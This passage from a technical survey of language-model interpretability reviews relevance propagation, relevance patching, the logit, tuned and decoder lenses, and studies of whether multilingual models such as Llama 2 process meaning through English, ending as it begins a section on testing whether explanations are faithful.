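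The new rules helped much more on Mixtral, which also uses softmax outside its attention heads, than on Flan-T5, which has only standard attention layers.

AttnLRP also scores individual neurons. Given "The ice bear lives in the", the small model Phi-1.5 predicts "Arctic", and AttnLRP identified a neuron in layer 17 that responds to text about cold. When the team switched off that neuron and strongly amplified one related to sweets, the model wrote about the treats of a candy store instead. This shows that manipulating the two neurons together can change the answer, but it is weaker evidence about their normal role, because strong amplification can take a model well outside its usual states.

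Arras and colleagues then compared the Berlin methods with ALTI-Logit on their corrected agreement sentences. The table shows how highly each method ranked the subject, measured by the Barcelona team's score, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | ALTI-Logit | Relevance propagation, fixed attention | AttnLRP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
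| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

ALTI-Logit is best on both GPT-2 models and AttnLRP on both Llama models, but Arras and colleagues could not explain why. In their Llama examples, ALTI-Logit gave a lot of credit to the marker that opens the text as well as to the subject. Information flow routes use the same underlying measure as ALTI-Logit, so this is a reason to be careful with routes from Llama models, even though the comparison did not include information flow routes. According to *Revisiting LRP*, AttnLRP and all similar methods ignore how transformers encode each token's position, and lose relevance as a result.

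### Relevance patching

The Berlin work met circuit research directly in 2025. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, used relevance propagation to predict the results of activation patching. One of the co-authors was Neel Nanda, who had introduced the method they set out to improve, attribution patching. It estimates the effect of replacing a component's activation h with h′ from another sentence:

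estimated effect = (h′ − h) · ∂L/∂h

L is the quantity of interest, such as the difference between two logits. The gradient ∂L/∂h is the rate at which L changes for very small changes in h, so the estimate is good only if L keeps changing at that rate from h to h′. Relevance patching keeps the formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from relevance propagation. For the non-linear function in a feed-forward block, this is equivalent to approximating the function with the same straight line through the origin that DecompX uses.

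A single neuron shows why this can help. GPT-2's non-linear function turns an input of −0.75 into −0.17 and an input of 1 into 0.84, so patching the input from −0.75 to 1 raises the output by 1.01. Attribution patching predicts a change of about 0 because the curve is almost flat at −0.75. The line from the origin to the curve at −0.75 has a slope of 0.23. Multiplying this slope by the change in input, 1.75, gives a prediction of 0.40, which is still too low but closer.

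The team ran activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences from the name task and correlated the measured effects with both sets of estimates. In each cell of the table, the first number is for attribution patching and the second for relevance patching.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
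| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

Relevance patching was more accurate in 23 of 24 comparisons across eight models, the exception being attention outputs in GPT-2 small. Its correlations were clearly lowest for Qwen2 7B, the largest model tested. This is a weakness because researchers most need estimates for large models, where patching every component takes too long. All the correlations also come from a single task.

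The method requires two forward passes, one backward pass and, unlike information flow routes, matched pairs. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) scores neurons for number agreement with a variant that avoids the pairs by multiplying each neuron's activation by its coefficient on the original sentence alone. The paper treats the results as a "hypothesis generator" for finding neurons with a causal effect. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the paired version to study how consistent circuits are.

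### Attribution, probing and circuits in one scheme

By 2024 there were so many overlapping methods that Ferrando, Gabriele Sarti, Arianna Bisazza and Marta Costa-jussà wrote a primer to organise them. It divides the field into methods that locate the inputs or components responsible for a prediction and methods that decode the information in the hidden states.

| Aim | Object of study | Methods |
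|---|---|---|
| Locating | Input tokens | Gradients, relevance propagation, deleting tokens, context mixing |
| Locating | Components | Splitting the logit, activation patching, circuit analysis |
| Decoding | Hidden states | Probes, sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features), translation into vocabulary items |

Attribution and circuit analysis are thus closely related, although they came from different communities. The primer presents information flow routes and edge attribution patching as responses to the difficulties of circuit analysis. It cites Value Zeroing in three places: as a way of perturbing the input, as a measure of context mixing, and as an intervention that sets activations to zero. Its categories describe how researchers use a method more than what the method calculates.

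The primer also warns that attribution methods often give conflicting results. It cites a proof that two popular methods, integrated gradients and SHAP (based on Shapley values), can be unreliable for predicting how a model would behave if its input changed.

Probing falls under the other aim, and the primer's recurring example shows why researchers need both. ALTI-Logit can indicate that GPT-2 prefers "has" to "have" because of the hidden states at "report". It doesn't show that those states supplied the information that "report" is singular, which researchers would use a probe to test.

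## The logit lens and the language of the middle layers

A probe can only test for a property that a researcher has thought of and labelled. The logit lens needs no labels or training. It applies the unembedding to the hidden state of a middle layer, which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The most probable tokens are what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. In 2024, a group at EPFL in Lausanne used this method to find out which language is most probable in Llama 2's middle layers as it translates a French word into Chinese.

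### Stopping the model early

In a transformer, the final hidden state is the hidden state after any layer ℓ plus everything that the later layers add. The logit lens sets those later additions to zero and leaves the rest of the calculation unchanged:

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = softmax(norm(h_ℓ) W_U)

Here norm is the model's final layer normalisation and W_U is the unembedding matrix.

The name "logit lens" comes from a 2020 forum post, *interpreting GPT*, by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who tried the method on a 48-layer version of GPT-2. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave words of roughly the right kind, and then better predictions. After "an aut", for example, the lens showed the ending "oreceptor" before the model's final prediction, "oregressive".

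The method works because each layer only adds to the residual stream, and because training usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Neither fact guarantees readable results. A network could rotate its hidden states at every layer and still do the same computation. The lens would then return gibberish, so an unreadable layer is not evidence that the information is missing.

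A group at National Taiwan University had published essentially the same technique for BERT some months earlier. In *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020) fed the hidden states of every layer into the output layer. They recovered over 80% of the input tokens from the middle layers of most BERT-type models they tried. But the middle layers of GPT-2 rarely resembled the input, probably because GPT-2 learns to predict the next word, while BERT learns to reproduce the word at each position.

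### The tuned lens

The logit lens works less well on some other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that for BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo, the lens also systematically favoured some tokens over others. Averaged over a large amount of text, its probabilities differed from the model's final probabilities by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, in most layers. By comparison, two Pythia models, one of them 75 times the size of the other, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

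Belrose and her co-authors saw two causes. The later layers may add something that is far from zero on average, which the lens leaves out, and different layers may encode the same feature along different directions. Their tuned lens corrects for both with a learned vector b and a learned matrix A for each layer:

TunedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Training adjusts A and b to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final prediction. Using the model's prediction as the target instead of the correct answer makes the lens less likely to learn the task by itself, which was the worry with ordinary probes. The tuned lens came closer to the final output than the logit lens did in every model family the team tested. Removing the directions that most influenced the tuned lens also tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output.

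Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a refinement of the logit lens called the "Jacobian lens", which replaces the later layers with their average linear effect on the output. But its readings are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model.

### DecoderLens: letting the decoder do the reading

Translation and speech models often have a separate encoder, whose hidden states never pass through the unembedding. The decoder draws on them through attention instead, so the logit lens cannot read them. Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, solved this by using the whole decoder as the lens. The team came from Amsterdam, Tilburg and Groningen, with part of its funding from InDeep. For an input w and an encoder layer i, they compute

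DecoderLens(w, i) = Dec(norm(Enc(w)ᵢ))

The decoder normally receives only the output of the encoder's last layer. Here it receives the output of layer i and writes a complete answer, so the result is a sentence instead of a single token.

In the medium version of Whisper, which has 24 encoder layers, one recording contained the words "gadgets that are not in use". Layers 1 to 7 produced nothing, and layers 8 to 14 produced unrelated text. From layer 15 the transcript was nearly complete, but with "not news" in place of "not in use". Layer 20 gave "not used", and layer 21 gave the correct words. Across nine languages, the information needed for transcription appeared in earlier layers than the information needed for translation.

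The clearest results come from a small transformer that the team trained to solve logic puzzles. Given a formula, it has to set each variable to true (1) or false (0) so that the whole formula is true. One formula requires exactly one of "not d" and "not a" to hold. At layer 3, the output set both a and d to 0, which makes both parts true and the whole formula false. At layer 4, it set a to 0 and d to 1, which is correct. For 87% of formulas of this type, layer 3 solved at least one part in isolation. The model apparently works out each variable separately before it combines them.

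Results on factual questions were less orderly. The team asked three sizes of Flan-T5 for the capitals of 193 countries. With normal capitalisation, some middle layer always did better than the last layer, but with lowercase prompts the last layer did best. For Colombia, one model gave "Bogotá" at layer 12, "Buenos Aires" at layer 19 and "bogota" at the last layer.

The decoder can do much more computation than a single matrix, which creates the same problem as a powerful probe. When the team passed random noise to the logic model's decoder, it still listed variables and values in the right order. In a translation model, decoding the first encoder layer produced a fluent French sentence that shared little with the English original beyond the topic of television. Fluent output from an early layer may therefore come more from the decoder than from the layer. Empty output is equally hard to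 interpret because the decoder was never trained on that layer's states. Langedijk and colleagues recommend using the method to form hypotheses and combining it with other techniques.

### Llama 2 between French and Chinese

Many people had assumed that a model trained mostly on English translates other languages into English internally. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama 2. English made up 89.7% of its training text, German 0.17% and Chinese 0.13%, though even the Chinese part came to 2.6 billion tokens. The team studied the versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which have 32, 40 and 80 layers.

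The main difficulty was to tell which language a token belongs to. "An", for instance, is a word in English, French and German. The team therefore built prompts with one obvious next word that differs between the languages, in three tasks:

- Translation: the prompt gives four words with their translations, and the model has to translate a fifth.
- Repetition: the model has to copy a word.
- Fill-in: the model has to supply the missing word in a sentence such as 'A "___" is used to play sports like soccer and basketball'.

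One translation prompt, after two earlier pairs of words, ends like this (中文 means "Chinese"):

```
Français: "neige" - 中文: "雪"
Français: "montagne" - 中文: "山"
Français: "fleur" - 中文: "
```

The correct next token is 花 ("flower"), and the prompt contains no English. The team applied the logit lens to the last token at every layer and compared the probabilities of "flower" and 花.

All the Chinese words and their English equivalents were single tokens, but only 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian ones were. The model can also begin "flower" with a shorter piece. The team therefore added up the probabilities of every token that could start the word w:

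P(language) = Σ P(next token = t), over all t that can start w

For "flower", these tokens are "f", "fl", "flow" and "flower", each with and without a space in front. For 花, they are the character itself and the first byte of its encoding. The sum is slightly too high for both languages, since "f" begins many other words and the same byte begins many other characters. To keep the languages apart, the team dropped words that start with the same token in both, such as "photographier" and "photograph".

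The tuned lens would have been unsuitable here because its training pulls the reading at every layer towards the final answer. If the middle layers favoured "flower" while the answer was 花, the learned matrix would turn "flower" into 花 and hide what the team was looking for. The team used the raw lens instead and accepted whatever biases it has.

### Three phases

On the translation and fill-in tasks, the probabilities followed the same pattern in all three model sizes. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor the English one had a noticeable probability. Around the middle, the probability of the English word rose sharply and then declined. The probability of the Chinese word rose slowly, overtook that of the English word, and jumped in the last five layers.

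For translation into Chinese with the largest model, Wendler and colleagues put the boundaries at layers 40 and 70:

| Layers | Entropy of the lens's prediction | Favoured language |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | None |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Chinese |

Entropy measures how widely a prediction is spread across possible tokens. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so an even spread would have an entropy of about 15 bits. At 14 bits the lens shows almost nothing, while 1 to 2 bits is equivalent to a choice among two to four equally likely tokens. In EPFL's news article *Does Artificial Intelligence work in English?*, Robert West, who heads the laboratory, said that Chinese becomes more likely than English at a later point, in the last four to five layers.

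The same pattern appeared in German, French and Russian, in Chinese with Mistral 7B, a model from another company, and in translation into Estonian with the smallest Llama 2. On the Estonian fill-in task, the model never got the final answer right, though the correct word was slightly more probable in the middle layers.

On the repetition task, unlike the others, the probability of the Chinese token rose together with that of the English token or even before it. In the other languages, the English phase was weaker than on the other tasks. The team suggested that the model has less need to go through English when a language has its own single-token words. Estonian is evidence against this, because only one of its 99 words is a single token, yet its repetition results were the most similar to those for Chinese. A simpler explanation may be that the model can sometimes copy a word without working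 out what it means.

### Concepts closer to English

Wendler and colleagues stopped short of concluding that Llama 2 translates "fleur" into "flower" and then into 花, although these results seem to show that. They drew a more cautious conclusion, based on how much of each hidden state the logit lens captures.

A token's logit depends only on the part of the hidden state that points along that token's vector in the unembedding. Anything at right angles to all the token vectors has no effect on the lens, but later layers can still use it. To measure how much of a hidden state h lies near the token vectors, the team defined its "token energy" E:

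E(h)² = (average of cos²(h, u_t) over all tokens t) / (average of cos²(u_s, u_t) over all pairs of tokens)

Here u_t is the vector for token t, and the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. An energy of 100% means the hidden state is as close to the vocabulary as a typical token vector is. In the largest model, energy stayed around 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30% just as the prediction switched to Chinese.

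The team concluded that the middle layers work in a "concept space". In this account, the first phase assembles the input into meaningful units. In the second phase, the hidden state represents the concept of a flower, the context and the required language, but the lens does not show most of this. Because Llama 2 learned mainly from English, the concept lies closer to the vector for "flower" than to the vector for 花. The third phase turns the concept into a word of the target language and discards the rest, so the energy rises.

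The paper illustrates this with a three-dimensional sketch, to which this example adds invented numbers. The first number in each vector represents language, the second the concept and the third everything else. Let "flower" be (−0.6, 0.8, 0) and 花 be (0.8, 0.6, 0), so the English word has the larger concept component.

| Phase | Hidden state | Logit of "flower" | Logit of 花 | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
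| 1 | (0, 0, 31.6) | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | (0, 10, 30) | 8 | 6 | 32% |
| 3 | (30, 10, 0) | −10 | 30 | 100% |

In the second phase, the hidden state's language component is zero, so the state is neither English nor Chinese. Yet the lens makes "flower" about seven times as likely as 花, because its logit is 2 higher and e² ≈ 7.4. The lens can therefore produce an English word even when the hidden state doesn't contain one. On this view, the team described English as a pivot in a semantic sense rather than a purely lexical one.

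The energy measure gives this account only limited support. Even at the end, when the model is about to write a particular Chinese character, the energy is only 30%. A hidden state can evidently encode a definite word at low energy, so 20% in the middle layers does not rule out a definite English word there. Low energy means that there is room for other information, but the measure does not identify it. Wendler and his co-authors acknowledged that they understood little about the structure of the concept space.

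### What the lens could not settle

The EPFL team listed several other limits. The tasks were simple and covered single words, so they may not represent longer or more culturally specific text. The study covered only one family of models, apart from the check on Mistral. The lens captures only what a hidden state implies about the next token, and everything else in the state adds noise to the analysis.

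The lens itself may also favour English. Northeastern's *Week 1*, a page from an American university course, points out that the unembedding also learned mainly from English text and may map almost any vector more readily onto English tokens. Such a bias could explain why "flower" gets a higher probability than 花 once the concept is present, but not why the lens picks out "flower" from thousands of English words. The team's own two-dimensional map of the hidden states suggests that something like this happens, since the states that favoured the right English word also gave high probability to English tokens as a group.

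As with a probe, a successful reading also does not show that the model uses the information, and the team did not intervene on the model to test this. By late 2024 researchers had begun to test the concept-space idea with activation patching, in *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024). *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) also uses patching, while *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) challenges the lens readings themselves.

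## Later tests of whether models work through English

The 2024 study of Llama 2 used only one method to read the model's internal states and did not intervene on the model. Some of the same researchers later patched hidden states between translation prompts, and another group at EPFL compared the logit lens with other probes. Researchers in Oslo also used patching, to find the layers at which the language and content of an answer become available.

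### Changing the concept and the language separately

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B pairs of translation prompts, each with five solved examples. In one pair, the source prompt asks for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the target prompt asks for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". The team copied the last token's hidden state from the source run into the target run at one of the 32 layers, and checked which word the model then favoured. Over 200 such pairs, the pattern was:

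| Patched layer | Favoured word |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

The patch makes no difference up to layer 11 because the last token does not yet hold anything specific to the translation. Even a state from a prompt that paired random words in random languages does not harm the translation at these layers. Between layers 12 and 16, the model still translates "lemon", but into the other prompt's language, so the output language has reached the last token before the concept has.

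To change the concept but keep the output language, the team patched a different position, replacing the hidden states at the French word for "lemon" with those from the German word for "book", from a chosen layer upwards. If the patch started at layer 15 or below, the model wrote "book" in Chinese.

These results would make sense if German and French words lead to the same internal concept, which the model then expresses in Chinese. But the model could instead have a separate German concept of "book" and a separate mechanism for translating from German into Chinese.

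### Averaging a concept over five languages

The team separated these explanations by averaging. If concepts are shared, the hidden state for a word is roughly a concept vector c plus a language vector l. The average for the same concept in five languages is then

c + (l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ + l₅) / 5

If the languages share a concept, averaging its representations across them preserves the concept and blends only the language part. If each language has its own version of the concept, the average mixes five versions and fits no translation route, so the model should do worse.

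When Dumas and colleagues averaged the model's internal states for each concept over German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian words, the model gave the right Chinese word a higher probability than it did with a single source language. Averaging over five sets of German-to-Italian examples brought no such gain, so the benefit came from the extra languages. The team compares averaging across languages to a majority vote, since some languages may lead to a clearer version of a given concept than others. The result also held in five other models, including Aya 23, which Cohere trained specifically to be multilingual, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

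One weakness is that Chinese was both the output language and one of the five averaged languages, so the model may partly have copied the Chinese word. A second experiment avoids this. The team averaged states from non-English words only and patched the result into a prompt that asks for a definition in English. The definitions were about as close to dictionary definitions as those the model wrote when asked directly.

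The averaging experiment rules out purely language-bound concepts, at least for simple nouns like "book", but English could still be the shared form. If Llama 2 turned every word into English internally, the experiment would average five representations of the English word "book" and work just as well. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue that the shared space is closest to English. They added steering vectors to hidden states to influence the output, and vectors computed from English text worked better than vectors computed from text in the prompt's language. This is stronger evidence than a logit-lens reading because it involves an intervention, but it also fits the 2024 study's proposal that concepts are shared and merely lie nearer to English.

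### The order in factual questions

Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, a study from Copenhagen and EPFL, applied patching to factual statements in models with broad multilingual training, including XGLM and EuroLLM. In one type of test, they took the last token's state from an English sentence such as "France's capital is" and patched it into the equivalent Spanish sentence about Germany. When they did this at certain layers, the models often completed the Spanish sentence with Germany's capital in English. The patched state specified what to look up and which language to answer in, but not yet the answer, and it worked with a country named in Spanish.

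In XGLM and EuroLLM, information about the relation ("capital of") reached the last token before the output language did. Both teams describe this as the opposite of the order in the translation experiment. The results seem to conflict less than this implies, because the relation is part of the task, much like the instruction to translate. In both experiments, the output language arrived before the answer.

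### Three readings of the same hidden states

*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, by Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut of EPFL, asks whether the evidence for English depends on the probe. It covers up to 12 models and 27 languages. For ordinary text, the team generated short continuations from a middle layer with either the raw logit lens or the tuned lens, and had a language-identification program label them. They compared both with a probe that never uses the vocabulary, a Gaussian mixture fitted separately at each layer:

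1. Run up to 100 prompts in each language through the model and save the hidden states.
2. Keep only the directions that account for 98% of the variance in these states.
3. For each language, calculate the mean and the variance along each remaining direction. These describe a cloud of typical states for that language.
4. For a new hidden state h, calculate how well each cloud explains it.

With equal weight for every language, the probability of language ℓ is

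q(ℓ) = N(h; μ_ℓ, σ²_ℓ) / Σₘ N(h; μₘ, σ²ₘ)

where N is the normal density with that language's means and variances. Suppose that only one direction remains, that the English cloud is centred at 0 and the Turkish one at 4, and that both have a standard deviation of 1. A state at 1.5 then counts as 88% English.

Each probe gives a probability for every candidate language, and the team summarised these in several ways. Dominance is the probability of the top language. The pivot rate is the share of prompts for which the top language differs from the language of the task. Agreement is the share for which two probes have the same top language. Here are invented readings for one Turkish prompt:

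| Probe | English | Turkish | French | Dominance | Pivot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logit lens | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Tuned lens | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 | No |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.45 | No |

The tuned lens and the Gaussian mixture agree on this prompt, and the raw lens agrees with neither.

On 882 exam-style questions in ten languages other than English, the raw lens gave much more probability to English in the later layers, while the tuned lens and the Gaussian probe favoured the language of the question. The gap between the raw lens and the Gaussian probe was widest for moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1, especially between half and three-quarters of the way through the layers. The team also followed OLMo 2 and Apertus from about 210 billion to 4 trillion training tokens, and agreement between the Gaussian probe and the decoded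 continuations stayed low throughout.

Nobody knows the true latent language, so the comparison cannot show which probe is right. The tuned lens is known to be biased towards the final answer, and the Gaussian probe has a bias of its own. It is trained on prompts labelled by their language, so it can identify Turkish as the latent language just because the hidden state retains a trace of the Turkish input, even if the model doesn't use that trace. The result depends partly on what the probe can extract, as in the older dispute over probe power. English in the raw lens is therefore weaker evidence for an English pivot than it seemed in 2024.

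The Gaussian probe also suggested that languages mix early in the network. Its dominance fell sharply near the start in Llama 2 and Aya 23 before recovering, and stayed low until the late layers in Apertus. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026), from Linköping, gives a reason to doubt such readings. It compares four measures of how much models share between languages, including a Gaussian mixture that also keeps only enough directions to hold 98% of the variance. In Qwen3, SmolLM3 and the larger BLOOM models, two directions were enough at the layers where this measure found the most sharing. The languages overlapped there because the method had discarded the information that separated them. A probe limited to those two directions identified the language no better than chance, but a probe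 on the discarded directions was right 96–99% of the time.

The Gaussian measure can also miss sharing between languages. It gave the multilingual XGLM 4.5B a score of 0.03, the same as OPT 6.7B, which was trained almost entirely on English. After further training on English tasks, however, XGLM did much better than OPT in other languages (0.55 against 0.41). A measure based on neighbours from other languages in the full hidden state gave 0.44 for XGLM and 0.15 for OPT. Across 21 models, this measure correlated at 0.90 with performance in other languages, compared with 0.52 for the Gaussian measure. Low dominance alone is therefore poor evidence that languages have merged, though it is unclear how far the problem affects the EPFL results, because the Linköping and EPFL studies have no models in common.

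### English, then content, then the final language

In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Shenbin Qian and Yves Scherrer of the University of Oslo returned to patching. They looked for cases where Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model from Google, translates a sentence well in one direction but translates a sentence with the same meaning badly in another. For example, it might do well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into Chinese. They copied the hidden state of the prompt's last token from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time.

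The copied state could improve a translation by supplying the meaning of the sentence, or only by supplying an output language. To tell these apart, the paper compared four kinds of donor state. The table shows the gain in chrF++, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation. It covers six pairs of translation directions. In each pair, the good run was into English, the bad run was into another language, and the reference is the English translation.

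| Donor | Source of the state | Gain at layer 15 | Gain at layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | The same sentence | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Shuffled | A different sentence | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Mean | Average over all good runs | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Mean difference | Average good state minus average bad state, added to the existing one | 6.7 | 29.4 |

Before layer 15, patching in a state from any donor gained less than 2 points. At layer 16, a state from an unrelated sentence worked as well as one from the right sentence. The unrelated state can only have supplied a signal to write English, and the model took the meaning from the rest of the prompt, which the patch did not change.

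Content began to matter one layer later. On four-option reading questions that the model answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another, accuracy with matched donors rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17. Accuracy levelled off at about chance with shuffled donors (0.26) and averaged ones (0.24). The matched state may carry little more than the letter of the right option here, so the translation results are better evidence about meaning. When both directions had the same target language, so that no switch was possible, the matched state at layer 17 raised chrF++ by 1.8 points, while a state from another sentence lowered it by 2.4.

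Most switches to a language other than English appeared only at layers 22–24, and they were less reliable. Patching from a run into Chinese changed the output language in at most 44% of translations into Khmer. Between Ukrainian and Russian, the figure was 8%. The same order appeared in two other models:

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
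| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Final language | 24 | 28 | 24 |

The separation is less clean in Llama 3.1, where the switch to English builds up over layers 10–13 and a matched donor already has a small advantage at layer 13.

Qian and Scherrer call the early signal an English default. The table of donors doesn't establish this by itself, because the prompts in the good runs asked for English. They also applied the logit lens to translations from English into Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian. The probability of English function words rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% near the last layer. But these prompts contained English sentences, which may have raised the figures. The early group also included another widely used language written in the Latin script, so the default may not be only English.

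*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026), a study from California, gives better evidence that models default to English. Srivastav removed the directions that encode language in small Qwen and Llama models, and the models fell back to English whatever the language of the prompt.

### Reconciling the patching results

The Oslo and EPFL patching experiments both showed that a model can be given an output language and a concept separately, but the results differ on which is set first. In the EPFL experiment on Llama 2, the output language switched from Chinese to Italian at layer 12, before the concept changed. In the Oslo study, most specific languages other than English were set well after the content.

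Part of the difference may lie in the languages. Italian is widely used and written in the Latin script, like the languages that switched early in the Oslo tests. The tests also differ in difficulty. Dumas and colleagues measured only the first token of a single word. Qian and Scherrer patched at the first generated token and then looked at the whole sentence, while the unpatched part of the prompt still named the original language. A patch strong enough to change one word might not keep a sentence in Russian when the prompt names Ukrainian. Neither study tested this, and the two studies also used different models.

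### Sparse features and causal effect

The Oslo team also tried to find out what the English signal consists of. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + Σ_f a_f d_f

Each d_f is a direction called a feature, a_f is its strength, and b is a constant. Training keeps most strengths at zero. In Gemma 3 4B, the hidden state has 2,560 numbers and the dictionary has about 262,000 features, of which 100–150 are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing, and they check this by reading the texts that activate the feature most.

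For each layer, the team took the difference between the average good state and the average bad one, and measured how much of it the 50 most relevant features could reproduce. For the switch to English, this share was 80% at layer 13, 48% at layer 15, 54% at layer 16 and 76% at layer 17. The features reproduced the difference worst at the layers where it had its effect. Using 100 features raised the share at layer 15 only to 54%.

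The team then removed features linked to the bad run's language, added features linked to English, or did both. The outputs stayed at their original 0–5% English, even when the interventions were made four times as strong, whereas patching with complete states had produced 76–97% English. The interventions used only the three to seven features per layer that remained after manual checking, so they may have covered much less of the difference than the full set of 50.

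The reverse happened with closely related languages. At layers 24 and 25, 50 features reproduced 91–95% of the difference between Nynorsk and Swedish or between Ukrainian and Russian, but adding or removing features did not change the output language. This is weak evidence against the features, because even patching in the complete matched state changed only 6–7% of outputs, compared with 0–3% without a patch, which left almost no effect for the features to reproduce. By those layers, the choice between close languages may depend on other positions in the prompt.

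Features can control the output language in other settings. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) reports that changing a single feature in Gemma 2 9B produced text in the intended language in up to 90% of cases. The Oslo interventions changed one position at one layer, so their failure doesn't mean that sparse features can never control language. The method also depends on how accurately an autoencoder rebuilds the hidden state. By the Oslo team's measure, accuracy was 90–96% for Gemma, 45–73% for Qwen and 26–55% for Llama. The team didn't run the steering test on Llama because its accuracy was too low.

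### Models trained on less English

Llama 2 learned from text that was about 90% English. For Apertus, an open Swiss model, about 40% of the training text was non-English, drawn from over 1,800 languages (*Apertus*, 2025). When Bayazit and colleagues repeated the 2024 measurements on translations between non-English languages, English words competed strongly with the target language in Llama 2, less in Aya 23 and less still in Apertus. The target language also took the lead earlier in Apertus. When the Gaussian probe's top language for Apertus differed from the language of the prompt, it was almost never English.

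Multilingual training doesn't remove English entirely. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens to translation tasks in 13 languages. When Aya translated from English into Chinese, several languages, including Japanese, became noticeable in layers 20–27, but English still had the highest probability. On the same task, Chinese dominated most layers of a version of Llama 2 with extra training on Chinese. The dominant language evidently depends at least partly on the training data.

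These models differ in many ways besides their data. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), from Tübingen, Toronto and elsewhere, controlled the data directly in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. They trained 12-layer models on five languages, with English making up 20% to 90% of the text. They then extracted sparse features from the feed-forward blocks and measured how evenly each feature responded to the five languages. In every mixture, features in the middle layers were the most widely shared, while early and late layers were more language-specific.

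Another model was trained only on French, German, Arabic and Chinese, in equal parts. It showed the same pattern, with the most sharing in layers 5 and 6, so a shared space can form in the middle layers without any English. Raising the proportion of English still increased the overlap between English features and those specific to other languages, from 77% to 84%. These models have only about 178 million parameters, but the team found a similar rise and fall in sharing in Llama 3.2 1B.

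## Testing whether explanations are faithful

Most of the methods described so far help researchers study a model. People who use a model's answer may also want a reason for it, either as highlighted words in the input or as a sentence written by the model. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects what produced the output. Suppose a model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's postcode but gives low income as the reason. That explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Highlighting the postcode would be faithful, even if the applicant found it unconvincing.

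Ratings by people therefore measure only plausibility. To judge faithfulness, the raters would already have to know how the model reached its answer, as Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, point out. A group at the University of Copenhagen around Isabelle Augenstein and Pepa Atanasova has developed automatic tests instead. (Circuit faithfulness, the share of a model's performance that a circuit retains, is a different quantity.)

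### Five scores for highlighted words

In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) compared six saliency methods, which score each input word by its importance to a prediction. Three use gradients: the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the word's embedding, and guided backpropagation, which passes only non-negative gradients back through the network. Occlusion blanks out one word at a time. Shapley sampling averages a word's effect over random combinations of the other words. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one example.

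The team scored each method on five properties:

- **Agreement with human rationales.** Annotators had marked the words that justify the correct label. The score is average precision, which is high when a method ranks those words first.
- **Confidence indication.** Each word has a saliency score for every possible class. The team used the gap between the scores for the predicted class and the others to predict the model's confidence, and measured the average error.
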